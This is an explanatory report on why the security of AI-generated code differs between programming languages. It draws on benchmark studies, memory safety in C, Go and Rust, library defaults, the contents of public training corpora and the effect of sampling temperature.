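| *BaxBench* | Python, JavaScript, Go, PHP, Ruby, Rust | 28 applications in 14 frameworks, 11 models | Applications that break under attack | Rust and PHP frameworks behind those for Python and JavaScript |

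### A different mix of tasks can reverse the order

The benchmarks disagree mainly because each covers different weaknesses, and in different proportions. A small example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose code in language X is insecure in 10% of samples for weakness A and 80% for weakness B, while in language Y the shares are 70% and 10%. Two researchers each write ten tasks per language. One writes five for each weakness, and the other writes six for A and four for B.

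| | Weakness A | Weakness B | Average with 5 A and 5 B | Average with 6 A and 4 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language X | 10% | 80% | 45% | 38% |
| Language Y | 70% | 10% | 40% | 46% |

The first researcher reports that Y is safer, and the second that X is. Nothing about the model or the languages has changed. If $w$ is the share of tasks for weakness A, the averages in percent are

$$X = 10w + 80(1-w) = 80 - 70w, \qquad Y = 70w + 10(1-w) = 10 + 60w.$$

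They are equal when $w = 7/13$, or about 54%. Below that, Y looks safer, and above it, X does.

Changing the mix of weaknesses can reverse the order of two languages only if each is better than the other on at least one weakness. CWEval's rates differ so much between weaknesses that a benchmark with only deserialization tasks would put Python far behind JavaScript, while one with only eval injection tasks would put JavaScript behind Python. C's last place is more robust, since C stayed last when the comparison was narrowed from all weaknesses to the 15 shared ones, though Go is slightly worse than C at verifying signatures.

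Weaknesses that models rarely avoid in any language make the languages look more similar but don't change their order. If half of the tasks were about log injection and nearly every sample failed them, averaging over all tasks would halve any difference between the languages on the other tasks.

Even two tasks about the same weakness can give different results. In the four-language study, path traversal was the most common weakness in Go, making up a third of the findings. In CWEval, Go had clearly less of it than the other languages. CWEval's tasks include unpacking an archive, while one of the Go samples in the four-language study saves an uploaded file under the name the visitor gave it, and a model can handle archives safely but not uploads.

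### Other reasons for the disagreement

The ranking also depends on whether a checker looks for one weakness or for all of them. The Java function that deletes a subscriber guards correctly against SQL injection, so it should pass a test for that weakness alone. The four-language study counts it as insecure because it contains a database password and shows the visitor the database's error messages. Passwords written into the code, often placeholders that the developer is supposed to replace, made up 27.8% of the findings in Java and 7.2% in Python, so checking for every weakness hurts Java's results more.

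Models are better at some languages than others, so the way a benchmark treats broken code can change the ranking. Counting broken code as secure makes a model's weaker languages look more secure, and counting it as a failure makes them look less secure. The conditional vulnerability rate avoids both problems by leaving broken code out, but as De Moura and colleagues calculate it, difficult tasks have little influence. They add up the working samples from all tasks in a language before dividing, so a task that a model solves 90 times out of 100 counts nine times as much as one that it solves 10 times.

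The prompt can also favour one language. CWEval's prompts name the libraries a solution may use, and if one of those libraries has an unsafe function, the model often uses it. The ten programs in the four-language study were originally Python applications, so they may suit Python better than the languages the researchers translated them into.

Most rankings depend on very few tasks. CWEval has about 24 per language, including the separate memory tasks in C. Drawing 100 samples for each task gives a precise rate for that task, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other tasks. In the four-language study, each of the ten programs counts for a tenth of a language's score. If one Java program had produced only clean samples instead of only insecure ones, Java's share of insecure samples would have fallen by 10 points. That is more than the 8-point gap between Java and Python, so a single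 program could change which of the two looks safer. One program couldn't account for the 39-point gap between JavaScript and Go, though a checker that is stricter with JavaScript could account for part of it.

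## How do a language and its libraries make mistakes likely or unlikely?

Some mistakes are easy to make in one language and impossible in another. Rust rejects a program that uses memory after releasing it, while C lets it run. Other mistakes are possible in every language, but a library can prevent them with a secure default, meaning behaviour that is safe unless the programmer changes it. If neither the language nor the library prevents a mistake, the code is secure only when the model adds a step, such as removing line breaks from a message before logging it.

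### Memory safety in C, Go and Rust

A memory-safe language stops a program from reading or writing outside the data it is working with, and from using memory that it has already released. C does neither. It doesn't check whether a position lies inside an array:

```c
int scores[3] = {10, 20, 30};
scores[i] = 99;    /* if i is 7, this overwrites whatever happens to be there */
```

An attacker who controls `i` may be able to overwrite data that determines what the program does next. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) cites industry estimates that memory errors account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, though estimates this high usually come from companies with a lot of C and C++ code.

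Go checks every array position while the program runs and stops the program if the position is out of range. An attacker may still be able to crash a Go server by causing it to use an out-of-range position, but can't use the mistake to read or change the server's memory. Go also has a garbage collector, which releases memory only when nothing refers to it any more.

Rust also checks array positions, but it has no garbage collector. Instead, every value has exactly one owner, and Rust releases the value when its owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, and the compiler checks that no borrower outlasts it. Assigning a value to a new variable changes the owner:

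```rust
let first = vec![1, 2, 3];
let second = first;        // second is now the owner
println!("{:?}", first);   // error: this line does not compile
```

The table compares what happens when a program contains one of four common memory mistakes.

| Mistake | C | Go | Rust (without `unsafe`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position past the end of an array | Reads or overwrites other data | The program stops | The program stops or doesn't compile |
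| Use of released memory | Reads or overwrites whatever is there now | Can't happen, because the memory is still reserved | Doesn't compile |
| Following an empty (null) pointer | Undefined, usually a crash | The program stops | Can't happen, because references are never empty |
| Requesting an impossibly large array | The size can wrap around to a small number | The program stops | The program stops |

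Rust lets programmers mark a block of code `unsafe` to perform operations that the compiler can't check. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) lists five such operations, including following a raw memory address and calling functions that are themselves marked unsafe. Programs need unsafe blocks to call libraries written in C, for example. A function can contain an unsafe block without being marked unsafe itself, so programmers may depend on unchecked code without knowing it (*Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code*, 2025).

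### How often generated C contains memory errors

The largest study of generated C is *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), with 331,000 programs. The team asked nine models for programs of at least 50 lines. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed". The team kept only programs that compiled, and 310,531 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

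They then ran ESBMC, a model checker, on each program for up to 500 seconds. A model checker searches for an input that makes a program break a rule, here mostly rules about memory and arithmetic. ESBMC found an error in 62.07% of the programs and proved that 8.27% had none of the errors it checks for. It was inconclusive on 26.99% and failed to analyse the other 2.67%, so at least 62.07% of the programs had an error. Rates for individual models ranged from 51.30% for Llama 2 13B to 67.01% for Gemma 7B.

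Bad pointers made up 54.54% of all errors, and overflows when reading input with the function `scanf` another 27.99%. Go and safe Rust prevent most such errors or stop the program when they occur. Using either language would therefore have removed most of the errors the study found, partly because ESBMC checks for little else. It does not check for SQL injection or cross-site scripting.

The checker is also strict, so the share of programs that an attacker could take over is probably much lower than 62%. More than a third of the errors (37.83%) involved null pointers, which a program can follow if, for example, it asks for memory, doesn't get any and continues anyway. On an ordinary computer this usually causes a crash. Tihanyi and colleagues also print a GPT-4 program that adds two numbers, in which ESBMC reports two buffer overflows where `scanf` reads a number. But reading a number into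 an integer variable can't write past the end of that variable. The actual flaw is that C doesn't define what happens if the number is too large.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, examined mistakes in memory allocation. They gave seven models 500 prompts, of which 100 were about allocating memory and 100 about integer arithmetic. Their analyser found a vulnerability in 67% of the answers about memory and 87% of those about arithmetic. All seven models wrote lines like this one, which reserves space for `n` integers, without first checking the size of `n`:

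```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An integer usually takes up four bytes. Suppose the program calculates the size with 32-bit numbers, which can't go higher than $2^{32} - 1$, and an attacker sets $n = 2^{30} + 1$. The result should be

$$4 \times (2^{30} + 1) = 2^{32} + 4,$$

but only the last 32 bits fit, which leaves 4. The program gets room for a single integer and then writes more than a billion of them. The repair is a single check that rejects any `n` for which the multiplication would overflow.

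Blain and Noiseux call many of these findings formally proven because a solver, Z3, found a value of `n` that causes the overflow. However, they had Z3 use 32-bit arithmetic. Most computers today calculate such sizes with 64 bits, so `n` would have to be at least $2^{62}$ to cause the overflow, which is too large for an ordinary 32-bit integer. The proof therefore shows only that the line is dangerous on a 32-bit system. Blain and Noiseux also wrote test programs for seven selected findings and triggered a fault in six, including two writes past the end of a buffer. They did not test whether the generated code worked. They founded the company that makes the analyser.

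### Models did best on CWEval's memory tasks

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 20 general tasks in C and 11 about memory errors, according to its project page. C ranks last because of the general tasks, and every model that de Moura and colleagues tested did best on the memory tasks. These results contradict the idea that generated C is insecure because C lacks memory safety.

The difference from the 331,000-program study probably comes from the method. A model checker such as ESBMC checks every possible input, including a failed request for memory, while a security test tries a few chosen inputs. CWEval's functions are also shorter than the study's programs, which have 50 lines or more, so there are fewer places for an error. Newer models don't explain the difference, because GPT-4o mini was tested in both. ESBMC found errors in 57.14% of GPT-4o mini's programs, but on CWEval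 the model, like other models, did best on the memory tasks.

Eleven tasks are too few to show that models reliably handle memory safely in C, and some newer models do worse on individual memory weaknesses. OpenAI's newest models do worse on out-of-bounds reads than its first ones, as they did in Cannavale and colleagues' tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate close to zero for integer overflow (CWE-190), the mistake in the `malloc` example, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest rate of any of the newest models.

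### Generated Rust and its unsafe blocks

If a model writes Rust, the compiler catches many memory errors unless the model switches the checks off with `unsafe`. How often models do this seems to depend on the task. In *AdaTrans* (2026), GPT-4o mini translated 104 short C solutions to programming contest problems into Rust, and about 1% of the resulting files contained an unsafe block. By contrast, the rule-based translator c2rust put 97.94% of its lines inside unsafe blocks. Contest programs are an easy case, though, because they read input, calculate and print a result, and don't need to call libraries written in C.

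A much larger example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. In Zig, as in C, programmers manage memory themselves. About 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and 78% of those blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks before the release. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and that about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. The translation follows the original Zig closely by design, so a program written in Rust from the start might need fewer unsafe blocks.

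Two bugs in Bun show what Rust's checks can and can't do. The first, an off-by-one error carried over from the Zig version, could make the program write past the end of a list. Zig can check for this, but Bun's developers had turned off bounds checks on macOS and Linux to make the program faster, so nothing would have stopped the write in those builds. The Rust version stopped with an error. Rust keeps bounds checks on in finished programs unless the programmer works around them, so some of its memory safety is a secure default.

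The second bug was new. Claude's code asked a C library to close a connection and then freed memory that the library still needed. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. Another instance of Claude, instructed to look for faults, found the bug before the new version was released.

This kind of problem is common in code written by people too. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents examined 19 widely used Rust libraries that connect to C or C++ code and found 269 defects. Of these, 213 caused undefined behaviour, which safe Rust is supposed to rule out. A model can therefore introduce a memory error by calling one of these libraries, even if it writes no unsafe blocks itself.

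Memory safety also doesn't help with mistakes in cryptography. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked three models for 240 Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt data. The encryption methods need a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. Rust's compiler can check that the nonce has the right length, but not whether the program has used it before.

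Only 56 of the 240 programs (23.3%) compiled. The researchers attributed 41.3% of the failures to calls to functions that don't exist. One of their examples is `generate_nonce()`, but they also show a program that calls it and compiled, so some of these functions may exist and the models may have used them wrongly. The 240 programs are also less varied than they seem, because the researchers requested ten for each of 24 combinations of model, method and prompt, with settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time.

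The researchers' own analyser flagged a weakness in 32 of the 56 programs that compiled. All 32 used `unwrap()`, which stops the program if decryption fails, so an attacker could crash it by sending damaged data. Two of them also had a critical flaw that CodeQL missed. One reused a nonce, and the other had its key written into the code.

### When a library requires the safe choice

Most of CWEval's tasks involve mistakes that are possible in every language. To explain the differences between languages, de Moura and colleagues inspected code samples from the first and newest flagship models in each family and reported a cause only if it recurred. Because there are so few tasks per weakness, these cases show how a language can affect security but not how often it does.

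The clearest case is about signed tokens. After a user logs in, a website can give the browser a token that says who the user is, with a signature that the website checks on every visit. The token itself names the algorithm behind its signature, and a careful program accepts only the algorithm it expects. In Python, the program has to say which one that is:

```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
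```

Without the last argument, the library refuses to decode the token, so almost every Python sample has it. A sample without it wouldn't work at all, so it wouldn't count towards the vulnerability rate. In JavaScript, a shorter call is enough:

```javascript
jwt.verify(token, key)
```

The insecure samples in JavaScript, Go and C check the signature with the right key but accept any HMAC algorithm. This explains most of the difference between Python's rate of 0.04 and the rates of over 0.7 in Go and C. The practical danger is smaller than it might seem from these rates, because an attacker still needs the secret key to sign a token with another HMAC algorithm. Accepting whatever algorithm a token specifies is much more dangerous in programs that also accept unsigned tokens or use public keys.

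The order is reversed for YAML, a text format that many programs use for their settings. PyYAML, a Python library, offers both an unsafe and a safe way to load a file:

```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)   # can run code hidden in the file
yaml.safe_load(text)                  # builds only plain data
```

About four in five of the Python samples were insecure. Most of those used the first version, and the secure ones used the second. In JavaScript, the ordinary way to load YAML is safe, so the rate of insecure samples is zero.

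Requiring an argument helps only if programmers and models are likely to choose a safe value. The token library requires an algorithm, for which `HS256` is an obvious and safe value, but current versions of PyYAML require a loader, for which the obvious value, `Loader`, is unsafe.

A safe default can also protect code that a model has already written. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven findings, one of which was in a Python program by GPT-4o that unpacked an archive without checking the file paths inside it. The attack failed because Python 3.12 rejected the dangerous path. The Python samples in CWEval's archive task have a similar flaw, since they call `extractall` without a filter. From Python 3.14 on, the same call blocks paths outside the chosen folder by default.

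### When the model has to add a step

In the archive task, Go has no safe default, but most Go samples are secure because the models add a check themselves. It looks roughly like this:

```go
target := filepath.Join(folder, file.Name)
if !strings.HasPrefix(target, filepath.Clean(folder)+"/") {
    return errors.New("file is outside the folder")
}
```

The first line works out where the file would go, and the rest prevents it from being unpacked outside the chosen folder. C and C++ samples usually lack this check. CWEval's prompts for those two languages include an example that unpacks an archive without the check, so the models copy the flaw along with the rest of the example.

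Cross-site scripting is a better example of a language making the safe version harder to write. In Python, a single call makes a username safe to show on a web page, and Go has an equivalent:

```python
message += html.escape(username)
```

C's standard library has no such function. The insecure C samples simply add the name to the page:

```c
strcat(message, username);
```

To do this safely in C, the model has to write its own function that goes through the name character by character, replaces those with a special meaning in HTML and reserves enough memory for the longer result. Most C samples leave this out, but current models can do it, as OpenAI's flagship models brought their rate of cross-site scripting down to zero across all languages.

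In another CWEval task, the model has to write a function that calculates the result of an expression such as `3 + 4 * 2`. Python and JavaScript both have a function called `eval` that does this in one line, but it also runs any other code in the text. Most Python samples instead use Python's built-in parser to split the expression into parts, which lets them reject anything other than arithmetic. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, and most JavaScript samples use `eval` or the equally risky `new Function`.

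### Do models take the shortest path?

De Moura and colleagues conclude that models use the shortest solution that the language or the prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. This fits the C code for web pages, where the safe version is much longer, and the JavaScript code for YAML, where the shortest version is safe. They recommend that library developers make the secure call the default.

But several of their own cases don't fit. For arithmetic expressions, the shortest path in Python is `eval`, but most samples take a longer, safer one. The Go samples for archives contain a check that neither the library nor the prompt requires. For a text search, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write code that does more than it needs to, which makes it less secure. Earlier models' code looked for the given words, while the newer models' code treats them as a regular expression,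 a pattern that can be extremely slow to match. An attacker can then submit a pattern and a text that keep the server busy (CWE-400).

The `malloc` example doesn't fit well either. C has a second function, `calloc`, which reserves the same amount of memory with a line of about the same length:

```c
int *buf = calloc(n, sizeof(int));
```

Modern versions of `calloc` do the multiplication themselves and fail if the result is too large. Using `calloc` would therefore have been safe and just as short, but all seven models in Blain and Noiseux's study produced the `malloc` version with the dangerous multiplication. Perhaps models write what is usual in a language, which is often also the shortest option.

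CWEval's prompts make it hard to tell how much the language itself contributes. The Python prompt for the YAML task imports the unsafe loader, so the rate of 0.80 reflects both the library and the prompt. De Moura and colleagues kept CWEval's prompts as they were, so their results can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by rerunning the Python task with a prompt that imports the safe loader and with one that imports no loader. If the rate fell to almost zero without the import, the prompt would be the cause, whereas a rate that stayed high would point to the library or the models' habits. The archive task also mixes the effects of language and prompt, since only the C and C++ prompts contain an unsafe example to copy.

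The prompt can't be the whole explanation, however, because different models respond differently to the same prompt, with the same import and libraries. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the oldest of Google's smaller models in the study, wrote no insecure working code for the deserialization tasks, which include the YAML one. None of its successors did as well, and almost all working samples from DeepSeek's newest models were insecure.

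Log injection shows that a short fix isn't enough. The Python samples typically build the log entry like this:

```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

Removing the line breaks from `msg` would take one short line in Python and little more in most other languages, but models of every family and generation almost always omit this step. In the tasks on HTTP response splitting, the samples check the type of the header's value and then use it without removing its line breaks. OpenAI's GPT-5 is the main exception on these tasks, with more than half of its working samples secure.

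In Python, escaping a name for a web page takes about the same effort as cleaning a message for a log. Many newer models escape the name but almost none clean the log message, so neither the language nor the length of the fix explains the difference. One possible reason is that public code escapes HTML far more often than it cleans log messages, but de Moura and colleagues did not examine the models' training data.

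## What is in the training data, and how does it reach the output?

One way to check whether models copy the habits of public code is to count how often programmers write the safe and the unsafe version of an operation, then compare the counts with a model's output. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can do this for their models, because the laboratories don't publish their training corpora. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) points out that the developers of many open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama, also release the model without its training data. The evidence therefore comes from public corpora, mainly The Stack and The Stack v2, which the open research project BigCode built for training code models.

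### Building a public code corpus

Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) built *The Stack* from a list of 220.92 million repositories, or project folders, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They managed to download 137.36 million of these, which contained 51.76 billion files. Only about one in ten files was unique, because programmers often copy each other's projects.

Kocetkov and colleagues then filtered the code by licence. They kept code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, and left out copyleft licences such as the GPL. Their tool found no licence for more than 80% of the repositories. The filter left 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 languages.

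They then looked for near-duplicates, meaning pairs of files in which more than 85% of the distinct words appear in both. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of files by 38.6% and the volume by more than half. Small models trained on the remaining Python code did better on functional tests.

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues used the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that collects source code. They took the latest version of each GitHub repository and this time included files without a licence. They used simple rules to remove files that were probably not handwritten code, such as those with more than 100,000 lines, those marked as automatically generated and those with hardly any letters. They kept one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring those from popular repositories. They also masked personal data, including passwords, and ran a malware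 scanner, which removed 59,442 files, or 0.009%.

None of these steps checks for accidental weaknesses. A malware scanner won't flag a database query built by joining strings, because the query isn't malicious, and the quality rules treat it like any other code. Masking passwords protects their owners, but the model still trains on programs with a password written into them. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suspect that models learned from these programs to put placeholder passwords in their own code.

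Newer open corpora have stricter quality filters, but these focus on qualities other than security. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, OpenCoder's filters use more than 130 language-specific rules, and Seed-Coder's rate files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. The large projects report results only on functional benchmarks, which don't show whether the filters affect security.

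### The language mix

The table shows how much code The Stack v2 contains in eleven languages after near-duplicates are removed, and how much of that code was used to train StarCoder2-15B, the largest model BigCode trained on the dataset. The last column gives each language's share of the 1,923 GB that Lozhkov and colleagues list for 32 popular languages and formats.

| Language | Without near-duplicates (GB) | Used for training (GB) | Share of training code |
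|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 353.9 | 211.3 | 11.0% |
| JavaScript | 1,115.4 | 200.0 | 10.4% |
| Java | 548.0 | 199.7 | 10.4% |
| Python | 233.3 | 191.6 | 10.0% |
| PHP | 224.6 | 183.7 | 9.6% |
| C# | 239.9 | 169.8 | 8.8% |
| C | 202.1 | 114.9 | 6.0% |
| TypeScript | 61.0 | 49.1 | 2.6% |
| Go | 54.6 | 25.8 | 1.3% |
| Ruby | 31.7 | 23.4 | 1.2% |
| Rust | 15.6 | 12.4 | 0.6% |

Java and JavaScript would have had much larger shares if BigCode had not limited each to 200 GB. After the quality filters, 480 GB of Java and 277 GB of JavaScript remained, compared with 191 GB of Python.

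The licence filter also changes the mix of languages. In the first version of The Stack, it kept 51% of the Rust code and 44% of the Go code by volume, but only 21% of the Java, 15% of the C and 8% of the JavaScript. Nobody seems to have checked whether the code it removed was more or less secure than the code it kept.

Other developers used very different mixtures of languages. Kocetkov and colleagues list 290.5 GB of C++ and 54.3 GB of Python for AlphaCode, a model for programming contests. CodeGen's training data included 69.9 GB of C++ and 55.9 GB of Python, plus another 217.3 GB of Python from a private collection. The amount of code in each language on GitHub is therefore a poor guide to the mix in a commercial model's training data.

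### Known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for outdated files among the 582.9 million file versions in The Stack v2. They used World of Code, a collection of the histories of nearly all public repositories, to check whether anyone had replaced an identical file with a newer version. Programmers save each change as a commit, with a short message describing it. If the message for the replacement contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", Jahanshahi and Mockus counted the old version as buggy. They also searched the messages for CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public list of known vulnerabilities in particular products.

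Each of the three percentages in the summary of their paper (17%, 17% and 2.36%) is a share of the group before it, so they are easy to misread.

| Group | Share of the previous group | Share of all file versions |
|---|---|---|
| Has a newer version | 17.30% | 17.30% |
| Someone replaced it in a bug fix | 17.31% | 3.0% |
| The fix mentions a CVE | 2.36% | 0.07% |

The 2.36% therefore corresponds to about one file version in 1,400. This estimate is approximate because the last two percentages come from a sample of commits, not files, and a file with many copies can appear in many commits. The method can be checked on the deduplicated version of the corpus, where multiplying the three percentages predicts about 24,000 files with a CVE fix. A full count found 19,944, or about one in 4,400 of its 87.2 million files. The fixes mention 6,947 different CVEs.

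Since The Stack v2 contains only the latest version of each repository, most of the outdated files are probably copies. Someone copies a file into their own project, the original developers later fix their version, and the copy stays unchanged. The median date of the updates was June 2020, more than three years before the snapshot that BigCode used.

The CVE figures are a poor measure of how much of the code is insecure, because they include only flaws that someone discovered, registered, repaired and mentioned by number in a commit message. A SQL injection flaw in a student's web shop, for example, will probably never get a CVE. The figures can also overcount, because a fix can change files that were never vulnerable.

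Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that 58% of all file versions had never changed after they were created. (They report this as 94.51% of first versions, which are 61.78% of the total.) They suspect that hardly anyone uses these files, since the first version of a heavily used program is rarely free of errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether unchanged files contain more weaknesses.

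### Insecure functions in Python corpora

Static analysis can also find weaknesses that nobody has reported. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the static analyzer Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, an older collection of GitHub code. Bandit flagged 6,965 functions (6%), fewer than the 10–15% they had expected. Some of the alarms are false, and there were too many to check by hand.

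*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) ran Semgrep on 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack, using 582 security rules and 104 rules for other aspects of quality. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%), about a fifth of them for security problems, or about 1% of all the functions. The most common security problem was unsafe deserialization, followed by SQL injection, two other kinds of injection and weak cryptography.

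The two security figures, 6% and 1%, differ partly because the tools define security differently. For example, Bandit flags web requests without a time limit as security problems, while Semgrep's rules classify them only as bad practice. The functions also differ, since Improta and colleagues kept only fairly short ones with a proper description, and programmers who describe their functions may be more careful in general.

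### No audit by language or age

No audit appears to have measured what share of a training corpus is insecure in each language, or whether the older code in it is less secure than the newer code. The audits that used analysers cover only Python, and Jahanshahi and Mockus don't break down their results by language. The idea that Java scores badly because of its old code depends on both comparisons, so this is a serious gap.

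The closest evidence comes from studies of cryptography. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2021) examined 895 popular Python projects. Of these, 155 used one of the cryptographic libraries in the study, and 81 of those (52.26%) contained at least one possible misuse, such as a fixed encryption key. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) reports misuses in 185 (88.10%) of 210 Java projects that use cryptography.

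This fits the idea that models are trained on more insecure code in Java than in Python, but the two studies used different tools and rules. The most common misuse reported in the Java study was combining several cryptographic objects incorrectly, which the Python study's five rules don't cover. In the Python study, 93% of the misuses were in the projects' dependencies, and only 12 projects had one in their own code. One mistake in a popular package can therefore affect dozens of projects, although a deduplicated corpus would contain that code only once.

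Part of the difference is probably real, because some libraries rule out certain mistakes. Java lets programmers start a secure random number generator from a fixed value, which makes its output predictable. The Python libraries that Wickert and colleagues studied don't offer this option, so code that uses them can't contain the mistake. Library design also affects which mistakes end up in the training data.

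Two other kinds of study don't allow a comparison of security between languages. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, analysed 31,267 vulnerability reports for packages in ten languages, but the number of reports depends on how many packages exist and how closely people examine them. Also, 49% of the reports for npm, the main JavaScript package collection, were about deliberately malicious packages. Other researchers have examined code on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which is also part of the training data for StarCoder2. The studies that *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) reviews include one that used one tool on Java code and one that used a different tool on JavaScript and PHP code, so their results aren't comparable.

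### Why the overall share misleads

Models can often write insecure code even if only 6% of the functions in their training corpus are insecure, because most functions do nothing that could be insecure. For example, a function that calculates an average contains no database query, so a model can't learn from it how to write one.

Suppose that 10% of the functions in a corpus perform a security-relevant operation, such as querying a database or encrypting a file. (This figure is invented, since the audits did not count such functions.) If 6% of all functions are insecure and all of these are among the 10%, then

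$$P(\text{insecure} \mid \text{relevant}) = \frac{P(\text{insecure and relevant})}{P(\text{relevant})} = \frac{0.06}{0.10} = 0.60.$$

When the model has to write such an operation, 60% of the relevant examples it has seen are insecure. Real data from Wickert and colleagues show the same effect. The 81 projects with a possible misuse of cryptography are only 9% of all 895 projects, but 52% of those that use cryptography.

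The overall share of insecure functions can also mislead when comparing languages. Suppose that in each of two languages, programmers write 60% of security-relevant functions insecurely. Security-relevant functions make up 20% of all functions in the first language, which people use mainly for web servers, and 5% in the second, which people use mainly for data analysis. Overall, 12% of functions would be insecure in the first language and 3% in the second, although a model would learn to write security-relevant functions equally badly from both.

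A useful audit would therefore count both the safe and unsafe ways of doing the same thing, such as Python programs that load YAML files with the safe loader and those that use the unsafe one. For log injection, it would have to count log messages that include unsanitized input, which is harder because auditors can't find them by searching for an unsafe function's name.

### How sampling amplifies a majority

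A model trained on examples that are 60% insecure may write insecure code much more than 60% of the time, depending on how the decoding algorithm chooses the next token. Most systems have a setting called temperature that affects this choice. At temperature 1, the algorithm picks each token with the probability that the model assigns to it. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the algorithm always picks the most likely one.

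Suppose that the model has to choose between exactly two options, a safe one and an insecure one, and gives the insecure one the probability $p$. At temperature $T$, the algorithm picks the insecure option with probability

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, the insecure option is 1.5 times as likely as the safe one. Sampling at $T = 0.2$ raises this ratio to the fifth power, so the insecure option becomes $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ times as likely, a probability of about 88%. The table shows the results for three values of $p$.

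| Temperature | $p$ = 60% | $p$ = 55% | $p$ = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 56% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Low temperatures make the output safer if most of the training examples are safe, and less safe if most are insecure. They can also turn small differences between languages into large ones. If 55% of the examples are insecure in one language and 45% in another, the gap is 10 points in the corpus but 46 points in the output at a temperature of 0.2. This might be one reason CWEval's vulnerability rates for single weaknesses are often close to 0 or 1.

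There is usually more than one way to write something, so a model can favor an insecure form even when most of the examples are safe. Suppose that 40% of the examples use the same insecure form, and the other 60% are split evenly among three safe ones. An algorithm that always picks the most likely option will write the insecure form every time. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they may differ between a banking program and a school exercise. Post-training can change them again.

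### A mistake that spread from forums to chatbots

The path from public code to generated code is easiest to follow for a single mistake. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, studied a short piece of code for a web server in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. The server adds the path that a visitor asks for to the name of its public folder and sends back the file it finds there:

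```javascript
const file = path.join(publicFolder, requestedPath);
```

In a path traversal attack, a visitor requests a path such as `../../etc/passwd` to get a file from outside the folder a server is meant to share. The vulnerable code pattern first appeared around 2010 and spread through programming forums and learning resources. Some developers warned about it, but most others didn't support them. Akhoundali and colleagues suspect that the warnings lacked support partly because browsers usually remove the `../` before sending a request, so someone who tries the attack in a browser will think that a vulnerable server is safe.

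Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for the pattern, then attacked the matching programs in a sealed environment. The attack worked on 1,756 projects. Popular chatbots produced the same pattern, even when the researchers asked for secure code.

Removing near-duplicate files doesn't solve this problem, because the same few insecure lines can remain in hundreds of otherwise different files.

The study makes it likely that the chatbots learned the mistake from public code, but doesn't prove it. Joining two paths is the obvious way to write such a server, so a model might do it even if it had never seen this pattern. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the training data and see whether the output changes.

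There is similar evidence for code quality in general. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers trained ten small models on three collections of Python code. The most frequent problems in the training data were also the most frequent in the output, but the researchers didn't calculate how closely the two matched.

Some faults don't come from the data. The model that Improta and colleagues trained on their Python functions often left out the parentheses needed to call a function and wrote conditions that made no difference to the result, though both faults were rare in the training data.

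### Does more data make a language safer?

More training data in a language generally helps a model write working code in it, though the benefit differs between languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 small models from scratch, each on one of seven languages. They varied the number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the number of training tokens $D$, and measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts unseen code. For each language they fitted a formula that can be written as

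$$L = L_\infty + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly. Like the constants $a$ and $b$, the exponents differ between languages. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. Python had the largest exponents, so it gained most from additional data, while Rust gained much less. Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all seven languages. Its training data had more Python and less Rust than an equal split, but its Rust code still did well on functional tests.

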